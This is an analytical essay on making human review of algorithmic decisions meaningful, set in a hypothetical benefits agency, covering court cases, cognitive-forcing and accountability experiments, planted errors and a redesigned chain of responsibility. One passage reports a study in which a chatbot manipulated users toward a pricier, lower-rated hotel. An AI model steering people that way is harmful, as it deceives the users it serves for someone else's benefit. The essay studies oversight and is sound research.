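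A legal requirement for human involvement gives people grounds to question whether that involvement was real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed because it suspected fraud. Uber said that members of a specialist team had made the decisions. The court held that Uber hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as solely automated. Without Article 22 of the GDPR, the drivers would have had less reason to question what the team did, and Uber would have had less need to answer.

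How well the reply works depends on who has to produce the evidence. The woman in hospital doesn't know how long the caseworker spent on her file or what was on the screen. The GDPR helps her because the organisation must be able to show that it complies, and Uber lost partly because it couldn't. The AI Act lets her complain to a regulator, but she would have to suspect a problem first. Rules that list what a reviewer must consider, such as California's, are easier to enforce than rules that require only competence or suitability, because an investigator can compare the list with what the reviewer opened.

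A successful challenge to the review can also affect more cases than an ordinary appeal. The SCHUFA case began with one refused loan, but the ruling applies to every credit score that a lender relies on so heavily. An ordinary appeal would restore the payment of the woman in hospital, while proof that no caseworker could see hospital records would cast doubt on every decision to stop a payment over a missed interview.

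## Design features that keep relays morally engaged

Caseworkers might still approve all 100 wrong payment stops even if their agency trained them, gave them a veto and recorded every click. They may see the recommendation too early to form an independent view, lack the time to check it, or expect nobody to ask about it afterwards. A caseworker who finds an error may have no way to prevent the next one. Experimenters have tested several remedies for the reviewer's task, mostly on students and online volunteers. Remedies for the whole chain, such as the authority to halt a batch of letters, are supported mainly by argument and past failures.

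### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The benefits caseworker sees "95, non-compliant" before learning anything else about a claimant. People tend to adjust from the first opinion they meet, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) argue in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that public systems often encourage anchoring, because officials see the machine's assessment first and then only confirm or change it. They cite a finding that officials who used RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, disagreed with it 3.2% of the time.

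One remedy is to have the caseworker read the file and record a decision before the system shows its own. Agudo and colleagues tested this order in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or towards innocence. A supposed AI gave its opinion either before or after they recorded theirs, and in the third case its opinion contradicted the statements. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before recording their own. Everyone in the first experiment read the statements before seeing the advice, so even those who saw it early had the evidence to reject it. But they saw only one mistake, after two correct answers, so the result may not apply to a caseworker who has already reviewed hundreds of files.

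*Cognitive forcing* designs make people think before they accept a machine's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

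| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw a wrong suggestion. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of people chose correctly with forcing, compared with about 72% of those who saw its suggestion immediately. These effects cancelled out, so forcing made no difference to overall accuracy.

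The gains and losses wouldn't cancel out at the benefits agency, where the model is right nine times in ten. With the same effects, forcing would correct about 19 more wrong stops a month but spoil about 45 more right ones. It would be worthwhile only if wrongly stopping a payment is more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly continuing one. The five-point loss could be chance, and picking ingredients isn't much like judging claims, but when the machine is usually right, any feature that makes reviewers more sceptical will spoil some right decisions. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* warns that two interventions can look equally effective even when one makes people override more often and the other less. An agency testing a new screen should therefore count corrected errors and spoiled decisions separately.

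*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective forcing methods as often frustrating or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

Newer results are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, such as towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating. Without protection, they followed its steer in 71.7% of decisions. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the steer in 63.0% of decisions, which didn't differ reliably from either other figure. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the writing may have weakened the warning or added nothing. *AI Watchdog*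 also cites earlier work in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions. According to *Who Does What?*, some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse, and physicians who see too many alerts can start ignoring them.

The plain warning worked without making people more aware of the manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. An agency therefore can't find out whether such a feature works by asking its caseworkers.

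Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that forcing still centres on the machine's recommendation and tells people little about the alternatives. He proposes tools that give evidence for and against several possibilities. At the agency, the screen might list evidence that the claimant ignored the interview, evidence that she had a good reason for not attending, and the missing fact that would settle the question. His argument is sound, but the proposal would help only if the list led someone to look for the missing facts.

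### Expecting to answer for the decision

A caseworker who expects to explain a decision has a reason to check it first. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students in a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

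*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related experiment, with the same kind of task, that indicates how much bias there was to reduce. Eighty students handled 100 events, and half of the students had the aid. On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six, the aid's instruction contradicted the instruments. Students with the aid followed the instruction an average of 3.92 times, and only one never did.

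The students had learned beforehand that the instruments were always right but the aid was not. They even underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Telling caseworkers that the model is wrong one time in ten is therefore unlikely to be enough. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

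Accountability helped when people had to answer for their performance or accuracy. The benefits caseworker currently answers for clearing the list instead, which may well make the bias worse. In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among students who had to account for their performance.

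Telling people that they are accountable seems to do little. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried it with airline pilots in *Automation Bias* and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help, but replacing one overall score with ratings on several factors did. On the caseworker's screen, a banner reading "You are responsible for this decision" would probably not help, but replacing "95" with the facts behind it might.

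No one knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, either. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that most experiments are short, while a caseworker may do the job for years. Wilkins also cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's views. People who know those views tend to say what the audience wants to hear. This leads to defensive approval, where a caseworker who must justify each reversal to a director with a savings target learns to make fewer of them.

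The agency could avoid some of this by having someone outside the director's line of command pick decisions at random and ask about both approvals and reversals. It could also require a short reason for each, so that agreeing with the model no longer saves work, but this may not improve judgment, given the disappointing written replies in *AI Watchdog*. Staff could paste the same sentence into every file, though this would be harder if the form required information that isn't on the screen, such as what the claimant said on the phone.

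### Time, planted errors and news of the result

The caseworker has 7.2 minutes for each file, but a phone call alone takes 20. If a proper review, including the call, the reading and a note, takes half an hour, one caseworker with 120 hours a month could review 240 cases. A caseload limit would cap the list at that number, and the other 760 payments would continue until someone had reviewed them.

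About 684 of those 760 people aren't entitled to the money, so at $600 each, the delay would cost the agency $410,400 a month. Reviewing all 760 would take 380 hours, or $11,400 in wages at $30 an hour. An agency that can't stop a payment without a proper review therefore has a strong reason to hire reviewers. The case for the limit is based on this arithmetic, and the limit hasn't been tested the way cognitive forcing has.

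The same limit would hurt people if it applied to new claims, because applicants with no income would have to wait in the queue. Friction is safest on decisions that take something away, so the agency could let the model approve simple applications immediately and keep the slow review for stops and refusals.

To counter fading attention, the agency mixes in cases with errors it has planted and checks whether reviewers catch them. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Planting gives reviewers more errors to find, which should matter most if the vendor improves the model until real errors are rare. Skitka also planted errors, but to measure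 automation bias, so those results can't show that planting reduces it.

Twelve planted cases a month would take up six of a caseworker's 120 hours. One month's results would be too few to estimate a caseworker's detection rate well, but six months' results would let the agency estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. If nearly every caseworker misses the planted hospital stays, the agency should change what the screen shows before it blames any of them. A fictitious claimant can't answer the phone, so these cases mostly test whether a caseworker notices that a call is needed.

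Caseworkers also need to hear what happened to the people they decided about. If they hear only about successful appeals, they will greatly underestimate their errors. Findings from a random sample of cases investigated by someone else would be more accurate. These should include payments that wrongly continued, or caseworkers will overcorrect in the claimants' favour. The argument for such feedback is strong, but its effect on this kind of review has not yet been shown.

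### What overseers do with an unclear job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing marks, then found they couldn't finish. Some felt useless or bored. One participant felt bad looking for marks to take away, while another had a better time looking for students about to fail unfairly.

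The participants then designed their own screens. They wanted a clear role, information about the AI's weaknesses, useful work and contact with other people. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade, because it drew them back into grading everything. At the benefits agency, leaving it out would be safe only if payments continued when the caseworker did nothing. One participant wanted to start with the cases in which the AI was least confident. That order would put the hospitalized woman, with her score of 95, near the end of the queue.

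Some groups wanted the AI to look like a colleague, and one drew a penguin that danced when a student gave a good answer. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like AI may increase bias. Some participants also wanted to share responsibility with the AI, which could make the work less lonely but leaves a claimant with one fewer person to ask. The workshops produced good ideas from a small group, but nobody has yet tested whether the resulting screens help people catch more errors.

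### Ethics sinks

Schmitz and Bryson use the term *ethics sink* for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something, such as an AI system, for a moral agent. If the agency tells the woman in hospital that "the system decided", that sounds like an answer, and she may stop looking for the person who chose the threshold.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies can control officials because officials make choices and mind losing a promotion, a job or their freedom. Engineers can build an AI that responds to incentives, but whoever operates it can remove that response at any time, so punishing it has no dependable effect and responsibility must stay with people. Officials can check a system's outputs just as managers check employees' work without understanding what happens inside their heads. This is Schmitz and Bryson's response to critics who say that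 nobody can answer for a model they don't understand. An agency can choose to buy systems that allow such checks, keep records and decide who answers for what, so an ethics sink results from the agency's design decisions and not from AI as such.

Robodebt supports them, because responsibility got lost between two departments even though no learning machine was involved. But their claim that this kind of checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy goes too far. A caseworker can find out whether a claimant was in hospital, but an official can't check today whether a prisoner will reoffend next year. With forecasts, officials can check only how accurate the model has been over many cases, which may tell them little about a particular prisoner.

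Schmitz and Bryson set three requirements for using AI in a bureaucracy:

- Keep clear and just lines of human accountability.
- Make sure that people can verify the system's outputs.
- Use AI only where it doesn't impair the agency's legitimacy, meaning that it faithfully carries out the law, or its stewardship, meaning that it keeps public institutions stable over the long term.

The benefits agency fails on responsibility, legitimacy and stewardship. Schmitz and Bryson say that a responsible person needs both discretion and something to lose. The caseworker could lose their job but has little discretion, while the director has plenty of discretion but little to lose as long as the public blames the caseworker. The caseworker also can't verify a recommendation without the hospital records. The agency fails on legitimacy because each month it withholds money from 100 people who are legally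 entitled to it. Schmitz and Bryson think stewardship depends partly on officials with different moral outlooks who question instructions, but every caseworker here starts from the same score.

The framework is an argument, and an agency could claim to meet it by producing an organisation chart. Gaube and colleagues provide a template that makes this harder, because whoever fills it in must state who may halt the system, when an overseer must pass a problem on and where reports go. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. They didn't test whether organisations that use the template do less harm.

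### Power to halt, object and refuse

The agency could first remove the team leader's countersignature, which adds a name but no information. It could then make one named official answerable for wrongful stops. The experiments on shared monitoring support this, as does the finding that teams of AI agents did better with a written safety specification and one agent who could fix any part of the program. The official must control the threshold and the staffing. Naming the caseworker instead would only make them more of a crumple zone, blamed for decisions they don't control. With a single owner, however, fewer people are left to notice when that person is wrong.

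An override corrects only one case, so analysts should also have the authority to halt a batch when they notice a pattern that suggests errors, such as several people on the list giving a hospital as their address. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker pull a cord to stop the production line. If the agency handles 250 cases a week, halting one batch for a week would cost it about $34,000 in payments to people who aren't entitled to them. The director should be able to lift a halt, but only by signing a written reason, so that a later inquiry would know who had seen the warning and what they did about it.

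In Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, staff sent their objections to people who were already committed to the programme. Agencies could avoid this by letting staff bypass their line manager, but whoever receives the objections needs the power to act on them. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send objections through the State Department's Dissent Channel, whose rules forbid retaliation. In 2017, about 1,000 of them used it to oppose President Trump's travel ban. The White House spokesman said they should "get with the program" or go, and the order stayed in force until a court halted it a few days later. A benefits agency should therefore send serious objections to an outside adjudicator who must reply by a deadline and can suspend a batch of decisions in the meantime.

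Protected refusal means that a caseworker can decline to sign a stop without losing pay or promotion. The case should then go to the director, because sending it to a more willing colleague would make the refusal pointless. Other caseworkers should also hear about it, since Milgram's participants defied the experimenter far more often after seeing others do so. Some staff may refuse because they dislike the law or the work, which is a reason to record refusals and let the director decide the case openly. Little of this has been tested directly in offices that use AI, and a formal right to refuse may do little for someone whose contract ends soon.

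### Hearing from the claimant

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a decision-support screen can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people feel distant from the consequences of their actions. Contact with claimants is the natural remedy, and it has some support from Milgram's results on proximity and from a study that the radiologist Yehonatan Turner presented in 2008. In Turner's study, radiologists read scans with a photograph of the patient attached. When they saw 81 of the scans again three months later without the photographs, they failed to report about 80% of the incidental findings they had reported before. But Turner chose scans on which they had reported incidental findings the first time, so some decline was likely even with the photographs.

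Contact can also make decisions less fair. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson, Klein and colleagues (1995) let people move a sick child up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three-quarters did so after imagining how the child felt, compared with about a third of those who tried to stay objective. A claimant who is charming on the phone might do better than one who is frightened or speaks little English. Caseworkers who hear about evictions all day may also burn out or stop caring to protect themselves, so an agency would have to limit and rotate the hardest calls.

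Contact is most useful when the claimant can reply. A conversation with the woman in hospital would tell the caseworker where she was, whereas a photograph might only make the caseworker feel sorry for her. Even if the caseworker feels nothing, the conversation reduces informational distance, which did the most damage in the real cases. The agency should make contact before it stops the payment, and it must not treat silence as an admission, which is what Robodebt did.

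### When to remove the human step

These features take staff time and also reduce an agency's savings. If better reviewers catch 70 of the 100 errors, the agency pays out $42,000 a month that it used to keep. It was never entitled to that money, but a director whose superiors judge performance by savings will see a loss. Such a director can raise the caseload limit and call the change temporary, lift every halt, and send objections to a committee that seldom meets. No screen can fix that, but publishing an error rate measured by outsiders would at least make it harder to hide.

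Sometimes it is more honest to have no reviewer. If caseworkers have no information beyond what the model uses, no time and no real power, an independent sample will probably show that they correct almost nothing. The drone overseers with a single button were in much the same position. The agency could then remove the caseworkers, say openly that it automates its decisions, and accept liability for every wrongful stop. It could spend the 120 hours of wages it saves on a phone line for people who want to contest a decision. Claimants would lose little protection and would know whom to hold responsible.

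Full automation suits small, easily reversed decisions if the organisation promptly compensates people for mistakes. It doesn't suit a decision to bomb a house. If a mistake would be irreversible and nobody can check the output in time, full automation and a token reviewer are both indefensible, and the organisation shouldn't use the system for that purpose. A decision to stop someone's benefits falls between these cases. The agency can repay $600, but it can't easily restore a lost home, and a phone call can still uncover facts that the model lacks. These are good reasons to keep a human reviewer, provided the agency pays for a real one.

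### The benefits chain redesigned

The redesigned agency drops its target of 1,000 stops a month. Payments continue until a caseworker completes a review.

| Person | Power | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Sets the threshold and can lift a halt in writing | Publishes the threshold and the error rate, and answers in person for wrongful stops |
| Analyst | Can halt any batch | Has a random sample investigated each month, runs the planted cases and reports patterns of error |
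| Caseworker | Can stop, reduce or continue a payment, ask for documents, or refuse to sign | Contacts the claimant, records a decision before seeing the score and gives a reason either way |
| Team leader | Can hold back cases above 240 per caseworker | Coaches staff and tells them how their cases turned out |
| Clerk | Can hold a letter that conflicts with the file | Writes to claimants before any decision and puts the decision-maker's name on each letter |
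| Outside adjudicator | Can suspend a batch and order repayment to everyone affected by the same error | Answers objections from staff and claimants by a fixed deadline |

When the model flags the woman in hospital, the clerk writes to ask why she missed her interview, but she isn't home to read the letter. The caseworker reviews her file without seeing the score, phones twice without an answer, and looks for another explanation. Because the woman had already agreed to a check of her records, the caseworker can find the hospital admission and continues the payment. If the caseworker misses it, the error may still turn up in the monthly sample. If several similar cases appear, the analyst can halt all payment stops based on missed interviews.

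Reviewing 1,000 cases a month would take 500 hours, the work of just over four caseworkers, and monthly wages would rise from $3,600 to $15,000. If the caseworkers caught 70% of the errors, 30 people would still wrongly lose their income each month. Each would have a letter naming the official who made the decision, and an adjudicator could order the agency to pay them back.
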